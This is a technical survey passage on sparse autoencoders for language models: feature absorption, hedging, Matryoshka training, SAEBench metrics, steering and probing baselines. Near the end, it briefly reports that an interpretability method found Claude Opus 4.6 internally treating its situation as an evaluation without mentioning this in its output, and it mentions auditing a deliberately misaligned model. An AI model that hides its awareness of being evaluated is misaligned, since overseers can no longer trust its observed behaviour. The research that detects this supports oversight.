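Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, work through the simplest case. Let $f_1$ be the feature "this token starts with S" and $f_2$ the feature "this token is the word *short*". Both directions have length one, they are perpendicular, and each feature has strength 1 when present. Every token with $f_2$ also has $f_1$. Now take two latents whose weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

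| | Encoder row | Atom |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $f_1-\delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Latent 2 | $f_2$ | $f_2+\delta f_1$ |

With $\delta=0$, each latent matches one feature. On the token "short", the activation is $f_1+f_2$, latent 1 has the value $1-\delta$ and latent 2 has the value 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2,$$

which is exact for every $\delta$. On other words that start with S, latent 1 alone gives an exact reconstruction. The squared error therefore cannot distinguish the correct dictionary from the others.

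The L1 penalty falls as $\delta$ increases, because the latent values on "short" add up to $2-\delta$. L0 changes only at $\delta=1$, when latent 1 switches off. If a quarter of tokens have the general feature and 5 per cent have both, the two latents add 0.30 to L0 with separate atoms and 0.25 with the merged one. The merged atom is longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving in L1. If all atoms have length 1, merging still reduces the L1 penalty, but the total on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1.

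After a full merge, each latent's encoder row and atom no longer match. Latent 1 still adds "starts with S" to the reconstruction, but its encoder row subtracts "short", so it detects every word that starts with S except "short". Latent 2 detects only "short" but adds both "starts with S" and "short" to the reconstruction.

A better encoder cannot undo absorption once the atoms are $f_1$ and $f_1+f_2$. The only exact code for "short" then uses latent 2 alone, so even a perfect solver would leave latent 1 off. Sun and colleagues attribute absorption to amortised encoding, but in this example the objective is enough to cause it. TopK does not penalise latent values, but merging the two features into one atom frees one of the $k$ active latents for another feature. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar two-latent model that both L1 and TopK favour absorption when the reconstruction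 error is equal.

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. One latent at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. The "short" latent's atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the first latent's. But its value is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's atom before switching it off.

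Absorption is often partial. A merged atom represents its two features in a fixed ratio, so if the general feature varies in strength, its own latent may stay weakly active to supply the remainder. In one artificial test, that latent had a value of 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and switched off when the general feature fell to 0.75. A latent can therefore be weakly active even when its feature is strong, because another latent represents most of that feature.

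### Splitting

A general feature gets no latent of its own if it always occurs with one of its specific versions and the latents for those versions all absorb it. For example, the dictionary may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the lost category may be the one the language model uses.

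Splitting can be fairly harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l, which a user can easily find and combine. The gaps that absorption leaves are harder to predict. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) tracks a latent for female words in a small model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents in the dictionary, it responded to "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents.

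A strong penalty can also have the opposite effect, leaving one general atom in place of several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, confusingly call this absorption too. Suppose $k$ specific features of one family are active together, and each consists of a shared direction plus its own perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. Separate atoms give no error but cost $k\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty per active latent. The shared atom alone costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2k$, so it is cheaper when

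$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha^2=0.5$, the penalty threshold is 1 with two active features and 0.67 with four. TopK autoencoders trained on artificial data switched within one latent of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. When only one feature is active ($k=1$), no penalty is high enough, so the formula does not apply to features that exclude one another, such as "this token is *short*" and "this token is *small*".

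### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied what happens when there are too few. Take the same data, with $f_1$ on a quarter of tokens and $f_2$ on 5 per cent, always together with $f_1$, but allow only one latent. If its row and atom are both $f_1$, the average squared error is 0.05, all of it from the missing $f_2$. Mixing in an amount $t$ of $f_2$ and rescaling to length one changes the error to

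$$\frac{0.20\,t^2+0.05\,(1-t)^2}{1+t^2}.$$

This is smallest near $t=0.24$, where the error is 0.038. The best single latent for reconstruction is therefore a mixture. The researchers trained an autoencoder on such data, and it learned almost exactly this mixture, with about a quarter as much $f_2$ as $f_1$. They call the effect hedging. A stronger penalty does not prevent it here, because $f_2$ never occurs alone and so never activates the latent on additional tokens.

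Hedging requires correlation between features, but not a hierarchy. When two features were negatively correlated, the first feature's latent included a negative amount of the second. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant offset included some of the second feature.

Widening a dictionary worsens absorption but reduces hedging. To measure hedging in language models, researchers added 64 latents to trained autoencoders, continued training, and measured how far the old atoms moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, the effect was largest with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to represent style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to style sheets,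 among other things.

The researchers attribute all such movement to hedging, because absorption changes a general latent's encoder row but not its atom. This attribution is correct if the new latent is more specific than the old ones. If it is more general, the old atoms could also move because they no longer need to include the general feature, so the measure may count some splitting as hedging.

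### When L0 is too low or too high

Latents also mix features in a dictionary that is wide enough if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents on data generated from 50 perpendicular features with correlated activations, 11 of which were active on average. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned every feature correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

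To see why a low L0 does this, suppose latent $i$ is active with value $a$, while feature $j$ is present with strength $c$ but its latent has missed the budget. Leaving out feature $j$ adds $c^2$ to the error. Tilting latent $i$'s row and atom towards $f_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ changes this to

$$\frac{(c-\varepsilon a)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $a=c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the error falls from 1 to 0.80. When feature $i$ appears without feature $j$, the same tilt adds an error of only 0.01. As the tilt gets smaller, the reduction in error shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and the added error in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the overall error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum. In a smaller test with five features and a true L0 of 2, training started from the correct dictionary with an L0 of 1.8, and the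 atoms moved away from it.

The proof does not fully match the experiments. It predicts that any two features that sometimes compete for the budget will mix with a positive sign, but in the five-feature test, uncorrelated features did not mix and negatively correlated features mixed with a negative sign. A likely reason is that the proof leaves out the decoder's offset, which can supply a feature's average contribution. With an offset, tilting an atom helps only if the missing feature is more or less common than usual when the latent is active.

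At an L0 of 5 in the larger test, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by error at equal L0 would therefore mean rejecting the one with the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer no comparable proof for an L0 that is too high, and the damage it causes seems easier to reverse. Autoencoders whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but those whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 never fully recovered.

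For language models the true L0 is unknown, so they propose looking at the atoms. If many atoms contain some of the same feature, they overlap more, which raises the average

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)|.$$

The overlap was lowest at the true L0 in the artificial data. The researchers then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents and a range of L0 values on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used 16 latents were most accurate near the same value. Most of the public autoencoders they checked on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, have an L0 below 100.

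This is good evidence that many autoencoders are too sparse, but weaker evidence for 200 as a target. Some of the overlap curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The measure also assumes that the true features are nearly perpendicular. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were most accurate at much lower values, around 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, although the best value varied by letter.

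Probably no single L0 suits every latent. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, the atoms' inner products with training activations suggested that some latents had become purer and others more mixed. JumpReLU did better than BatchTopK at such high L0s, perhaps because it has a separate threshold for each latent. The right L0 also depends on width. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, it fell from 11 to about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once.

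### Matryoshka training

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nested Russian dolls, counter absorption through the loss. Bussmann and colleagues choose a set $\mathcal N$ of increasing sizes, the last being the full dictionary, and require the first $n$ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves for each $n$ in the set:

$$\sum_{n\in\mathcal N}\big\|x-(D_{1:n}z_{1:n}+b)\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $D_{1:n}$ holds the first $n$ atoms and $z_{1:n}$ holds their values. The encoder runs only once, and the full loss adds the usual term for dead latents.

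Suppose the smallest group contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the full dictionary also contains the "short" latent. With separate atoms, the small group reconstructs $f_1$ on the token "short", leaving an error of 1, and the full dictionary has no error. With absorption, the general latent is off, so the small group reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss on each "short" token.

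Bussmann and colleagues trained these autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Representing a word's first letter typically took one latent, compared with three for BatchTopK. Explained variance was slightly lower, at 70 per cent compared with 72 per cent for BatchTopK.

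However, the small groups are narrow autoencoders, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues argue in *Feature Hedging* that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. They propose giving each group's error its own weight. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder row, while hedging adds it, so the right weights can make the two effects cancel. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the small group gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, they weighted each group 0.75 times as heavily as the next larger one. This improved concept detection, splitting and targeted removal compared with both equal weights and ordinary training. Removing a false cue worked better with higher weights, and they could not explain why. One weight per group cannot balance every pair of features. Even without this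 correction, Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, so accepting more hedging to reduce absorption seems worthwhile there.

Jin and colleagues add a penalty that squares each latent's values, sums them over a batch of tokens and takes the square root, then adds the results across latents. Suppose a general feature occurs alone on 100 tokens and together with a specific one on a single token, always at strength 1. An L1 penalty would be 102 if the features have separate atoms and 101.4 if the specific latent's atom combines both, so merging lowers it. The new penalty is $\sqrt{101}+1=11.05$ with separate atoms and $\sqrt{100}+\sqrt2=11.41$ with the combined atom, so merging raises it. Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only to latents with similar atoms, so that unrelated features do not merge. It does not remove absorption completely. For a typical pair in their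 trained autoencoders, the penalty is lowest when the specific latent still takes over about a tenth of the general feature.

### Masking words in the training text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, change the training data, but not the loss, to break up patterns of features that occur together. They replace each token with "..." at a probability of 0.3, run the language model on the altered text, and train the autoencoder on the resulting activations. This mask hides tokens from the language model, unlike a sparse mask, which selects latents inside the autoencoder.

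They tested the method on Matryoshka autoencoders with 4,096 latents. In the table, a higher score means less absorption.

| Model | Training text | L0 = 20 | L0 = 40 | L0 = 80 | L0 = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Ordinary | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M | Masked | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Masked | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

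Masking reduced absorption at every L0 on Pythia, but only at 20 and 40 on Gemma. At an L0 of 20 on Pythia, explained variance fell from 72.2 to 71.3 per cent, while concept detection rose from 73.5 to 75.6. At an L0 of 80, concept detection fell by about a point. Classifiers tested on data unlike their training data improved slightly on both models. The scores don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

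It is not obvious why masking would prevent absorption like that in the "short" example. Replacing the word removes both features at once, and wherever the word remains, it still starts with S. Masking can only weaken links between a token's features and its context. Raising L0 from 20 to 40 improved the score more than masking did, by 5.5 points versus 2.4 on Pythia and 6.6 versus 3.8 on Gemma.

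## How feature quality is measured

Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations slightly worse than BatchTopK autoencoders but show far less feature absorption, so which is better depends on the measure. Some measures use only the latent values, which the encoder and its selection rule produce. Others also use the decoder atoms, and a steering score uses only the atoms.

| Measure | What it compares | Part it judges |
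|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Activations and their reconstructions | Both |
| Loss recovered | The language model's predictions with and without the reconstruction | Both |
| Automated explanation score | A description and the latent's activity | Encoder |
| Sparse probing | A few latent values and a labelled concept | Encoder |
| Absorption score | Contributions of different latents to a known direction | Both |
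| Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation | Classifiers before and after switching off latents | Both |
| RAVEL | The model's answers before and after an edit | Both |
| Steering score | Generated text after adding an atom | Decoder |

The last column lists only what is used to calculate the score. The encoder and decoder are trained together, so a fault in one can still cause a bad score for the other.

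### Reconstruction and prediction

Explained variance treats an error in any direction alike, although the language model may be sensitive to some directions and ignore others. Loss recovered takes this into account by running the rest of the model on the reconstruction. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction loss, $H_{\text{rec}}$ the loss with the reconstruction and $H_0$ the loss with an activation of all zeros, it is

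$$\frac{H_0-H_{\text{rec}}}{H_0-H_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Suppose the three losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 12. The score is then 9.8/10, or 98 per cent. If the comparison used the mean activation instead of zeros and gave a loss of 4.0, the same autoencoder would score 90 per cent.

The raw increase of 0.2 needs no such baseline, but how bad it is depends on the starting loss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because further improvements take more compute as the loss falls. Bushnaq therefore prefers to convert the damaged loss into the compute needed to train a model to that loss, as Gao and colleagues did for GPT-4. For the best autoencoders of the time, inserted at only one layer, the result was usually less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the original compute. In a reply, Neel Nanda agreed in principle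 but said the right conversion curve is hard to find for most models.

### Scoring an explanation

SAEBench's automated score works much like O'Neill and colleagues' test on GPT-2. One language model describes a latent, and another uses the description to predict when it is active. The second model judges 14 unlabelled passages, of which two contain the latent's strongest activations, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents that are not dead.

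Suppose a latent is active in the four selected passages and in none of the ten random ones. The judge correctly marks three of the four as active and wrongly marks one random passage as active. It gets 3 + 9 = 12 of the 14 answers right, a score of 0.86. But a judge that always answers "inactive" gets 10/14, or 0.71, without reading the description, so 0.86 is only halfway between the score for a useless description and a perfect score. The F1 score, which O'Neill and colleagues used, would be 0.75 for the first judge and zero for the second.

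Random passages are also easy to rule out. If a latent is active only on dogs, the description "animals" could still get a perfect score, as long as no random passage mentions another animal. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using hard negatives, such as passages about cats for the dog latent, to test whether a description separates a latent from similar ones.

The score doesn't depend on the atom, so absorption can go unnoticed. The latent for "short" could get a perfect score with the description "the word *short*", even though its atom also adds "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma Scope latents scored well above neurons, principal components and single entries of the activation. The score has been much less useful for choosing between autoencoder designs, which tend to score similarly.

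### Detecting labelled concepts

Sparse probing starts from a labelled concept and looks for latents that detect it. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent's value over the tokens of a text, choose the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and train a classifier on those $k$ values. Their 35 yes-or-no tasks cover subjects such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. With $k = 1$, the classifier was clearly more accurate using a latent from any of the autoencoders than using a single entry of the activation, which gave 65 per cent accuracy on Gemma-2-2B. The differences among the autoencoders were small and noisy.

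The absorption score also needs the atoms. It uses a supervised probe for a word's first letter, whose direction $p$ stands in for the true feature. A latent with value $z_i$ and atom $d_i$ contributes $z_i\,d_i^\top p$ to that direction. Karvonen and colleagues identify the main latents for the letter by sparse probing, and add up their contributions to get $M$ and those of the absorbing latents to get $A$. When the main latents supply less of the direction than the activation contains, the score for that token is

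$$\frac{A}{A+M}.$$

If the "starts with S" latent contributes 0.2 on the word "short" and the "short" latent contributes 0.6, the score is 0.75. Tokens without absorption count as zero in the average.

The definition of an absorbing latent has changed. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, a latent had to supply at least 40 per cent of the probe direction. Under the settings in the later paper, any latent other than the main one counts if its contribution is positive. This detects absorption by several latents, but it also counts accidental overlap. If the main latent contributes 0.8 and 50 unrelated latents contribute 0.004 each, the score is 0.2 even though there is no real absorption. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable.

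Dead latents can distort the absorption score too. In the first release, ReLU autoencoders had unusually little absorption. After Karvonen and colleagues improved the training, ReLU autoencoders had the most absorption of any design. They now believe the earlier score was low because a large share of the latents were dead. A dead latent for "short", for example, cannot absorb the "starts with S" feature.

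### Removing and editing concepts

Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, tests whether a few latents contain all of an unwanted concept. In one version, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The test switches off the latents most closely tied to gender, usually 20 of them, and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.74, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 0.95. The score is the share of the possible improvement:

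$$\frac{0.74-0.62}{0.95-0.62}=0.36.$$

Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, tests whether removing one concept leaves others alone. Each class in a dataset has its own classifier and its own set of latents. The score is the average fall in a classifier's accuracy when its own latents are off, minus the average fall when another class's latents are off. If the first is 0.15 and the second 0.02, the score is 0.13. (The paper prints the formula with the opposite sign but treats higher scores as better.)

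Both tests keep the reconstruction error. If $z'$ is the code after switching off the latents, the edited activation is

$$x'=x+D(z'-z).$$

Poor reconstruction alone therefore does not disturb the classifier. But any part of the gender signal that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct remains in $x'$, and switching off latents cannot remove it.

RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests edits to latent values by checking the language model's answers. One edit tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. A mask trained on labelled examples selects which latent values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The score averages how often the intended answer changes and how often the other answers stay the same, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5. A supervised method that learns its own directions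 in activation space reached 0.87. Unlike SCR and TPP, RAVEL discards the reconstruction error, because keeping it often lowered the score by about 0.02.

Even when an edit successfully changes a model's answer, the model may not normally produce its answer that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample, which can be illustrated with an activation of two numbers. The first entry is 1 for French cities and −1 for Japanese ones, and has no effect on the output. The second entry is always 0 in normal use, but any other value would change the answer. Paris is then $(1,0)$ and Tokyo is $(-1,0)$. Replacing Paris's component along the direction $(1,1)$ with Tokyo's gives $(0,-1)$, which changes the answer through the second entry, even though the model does not normally use it.

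### Where SAEBench's rankings part

SAEBench combines these tests with an eighth, unlearning, which sets selected latents to negative values to remove knowledge of dangerous biology. Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 autoencoders that they trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. These covered seven designs: ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, gated, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and P-anneal, which changes the shape of its sparsity penalty during training. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from about 20 to 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues trained them all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain the results.

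On the widest Gemma dictionaries, at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best loss recovered, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka ranked fifth in loss recovered, but in the usual L0 range it was best or nearly best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. P-anneal had less absorption than the gated design despite worse reconstruction. ReLU had the worst reconstruction at every sparsity and did poorly on most other measures, but it was the best at detecting a concept with one latent when L0 was above 200.

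Reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to the other measures. A researcher who relied on it would correctly reject ReLU, the weakest design overall, but would also reject Matryoshka, which did best on most of the tests that involve particular concepts. The other designs were often hard to tell apart on those tests. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's lead in SCR disappeared, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly.

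The best level of sparsity also differs between measures. Explanation scores were often higher at a low L0, while TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a low L0 forces several concepts into one latent, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found on artificial data. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise, and advise against combining the measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Most of the measures cover only labelled concepts, so they test a small fraction of each dictionary.

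### Whether explainable autoencoders steer better

Steering pushes a model's text towards a concept by adding a multiple of an atom to the activation during generation. A latent's description is based on its activity, which the encoder determines, but steering uses only its atom. The description can therefore differ from the effect of steering, as Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between encoder rows and atoms.

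Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the connection between interpretability and steering performance on 90 autoencoders. They trained five designs at six sparsity levels on each of three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. They measured interpretability with SAEBench's explanation score. To measure steering, they used a language model to rate the output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives a score of zero.

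Wang and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the ranking of autoencoders by interpretability with their ranking by steering performance. The rankings agree on a pair of autoencoders if the more interpretable one also steers better. Apart from ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It was 0.298, so the rankings agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

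This modest correlation partly reflects differences in sparsity. Among autoencoders with similar L0, the correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50, 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. The average across all six L0 levels was 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents they expected to steer well. They amplified each latent, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept the latents that produced large changes in either direction. Selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, with similar gains on the other two models. Average scores were about 30 per cent higher than with the best earlier selection method. The paper reports this improvement as 52.52 per cent, which is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection.

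After selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is good evidence against choosing an autoencoder for steering by its average explanation score. It does not show that explainable latents steer no better than others in the same dictionary, because the interpretability score still covered the whole autoencoder, while the steering score covered only the few selected latents. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. This fits the idea that a latent's effects matter more for steering than the inputs that activate it.

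Simple alternatives can also beat latents at steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama-3.1-8B answers. A direction computed from average activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for the same method applied to latents. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

### Probing against simple baselines

If latents match concepts, classifiers built on them should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma Scope autoencoders on Gemma-2-9B. They trained classifiers on 16 or 128 latents and compared them with five ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activation.

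Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data, and measured whether adding autoencoder latents to the options improved test results. They selected methods this way because trying many autoencoders and reporting the best one on the test data would exaggerate their value. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated practitioner chose latents on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Latents brought no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons, they also did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

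Latents usually did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase, which showed that the description was too broad.

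An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for latents, possibly because its baseline was weak. The study took each latent's highest value across all the tokens of a text and did the same for each entry of the raw activation. This summarises the activation poorly, because its individual entries have no particular meaning. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, latents from the last token alone beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets, and latents' highest values across tokens did so on 19.6 per cent. The second figure fell to 8.7 per cent when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

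SAEBench's more favourable probing results also depend on the baseline. A single latent performs much better than a single entry of the activation, but even 128 latents usually perform worse than a classifier that can use every entry. Kantamneni and colleagues found a slight but statistically insignificant improvement from older to newer designs.

Latents helped the researchers notice problems in two datasets. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent was active on many ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical. In the other, latents showed that AI-written texts ended in a full stop more often than human ones. Logistic regression also revealed both problems once the researchers looked at what it responded to. Latents still have a practical advantage for exploration, because public websites already describe many of them and one dictionary covers many concepts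 at once.

Kantamneni and colleagues caution that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage in probing. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against using latents to classify known concepts than against the dictionaries themselves.

### Preserving linear readouts

Two reconstructions with the same error can lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) measures this difference with classifiers and other linear predictors fitted to the activations. The "decoder" in the title refers to these predictors, not to the autoencoder's matrix of atoms.

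Let $X$ hold one activation per row for $n$ tokens, and let $y$ list a number to predict for each token. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, gives the predictions $K_X y$, where

$$K_X=X(X^\top X+n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top.$$

Fitting a new readout to the reconstructions $\hat X$ gives the predictions $K_{\hat X}\,y$. The distortion is the squared difference between the two sets of predictions, summed over many possible targets $y$.

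Suppose two tokens have activations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and $n\lambda=1$. One autoencoder reconstructs the first token as $(0.5,0)$ and the second perfectly. Another reconstructs the first token perfectly and the second as $(0,0.5)$. Both have a squared error of 0.25. For the target $y=(1,0)$, the readout from the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first token, while the readout from the first autoencoder's reconstructions predicts 0.2, a distortion of 0.09. The second autoencoder has no distortion on this target but a distortion of 0.09 on the target $(0,1)$.

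Deshpande adds the distortion to the training loss, which gives weaker directions more weight relative to stronger ones. If $s$ is the total squared size of the activations along a direction, leaving out that direction adds $s$ to the squared error but only $\left(\frac{s}{s+n\lambda}\right)^2$ to the distortion. With $n\lambda=1$, two directions of size 100 and 4 add 100 and 4 to the error, but 0.98 and 0.64 to the distortion. Deshpande also proves that if the only limit were the number of dimensions kept, minimizing either measure would keep the same directions. Any benefit must therefore come from something this simple case leaves out, such as sparsity or overlapping features.

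Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with the extra term used in only one autoencoder of each pair. Each autoencoder had 16,384 latents and a budget of 32 active latents per token. The extra term reduced the distortion by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent, and the normalised error, relative to the squared length of the centred activations, was also very slightly lower. About two-thirds of random targets became clearly easier to predict, and roughly 9 per cent became harder.

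Readouts improved, but not every other measure did. With the new reconstructions in place, GPT-2's predictions on ordinary text were at least as close to its original predictions as they were with the old reconstructions. But the model did 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points worse at indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Unlike a fitted readout, the model's later layers cannot adapt to changed activations. On Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to five latents were also slightly worse at identifying concepts, although this test compared only one pair of autoencoders. Reconstructions can therefore preserve more information without concentrating it in a few recognisable latents.

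### From decomposition to practical tests

Leading laboratories have moved towards judging interpretability by its results on practical problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically.

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards new studies of model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misaligned behaviour and the concern that models increasingly reason without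 putting their thoughts into words.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the dictionary with text. They train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation but did not mention this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured whether the descriptions helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the method did better than the baselines.

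Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders. The June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* calls them a valuable tool and presents a new version, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

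## Tests with a random encoder or decoder

An autoencoder's score is hard to interpret without knowing how one that had learned much less would score. Korznikov and colleagues, who developed OrtSAE, therefore fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they report that these baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders on explanation, probing and editing scores. In the detailed results, the baselines come surprisingly close on some measures, but no single baseline matches on all of them, and the closest one is far from random.

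### Recovering 3,200 known features

The first experiment used artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each combining about 20 of 3,200 random feature directions. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. In one version, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common feature appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000.

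| Autoencoder | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU still explained 67 per cent of the variance in the first version and 71 per cent in the second. As with matching pursuit on SynthSAEBench, wrong atoms can fit the data when there are few dimensions. Here, picking 20 of 3,200 random atoms in sequence could account for nearly 90 per cent of a random vector's squared length without any learning. A one-pass encoder picks atoms less efficiently, but it can also fit the data with wrong ones.

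When feature frequencies are unequal, learning rare features also does little to improve the training objective. Almost all the recovered features were common. With the frequency distribution used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 60 per cent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. The features TopK missed therefore made up most of the dictionary but accounted for little of the data.

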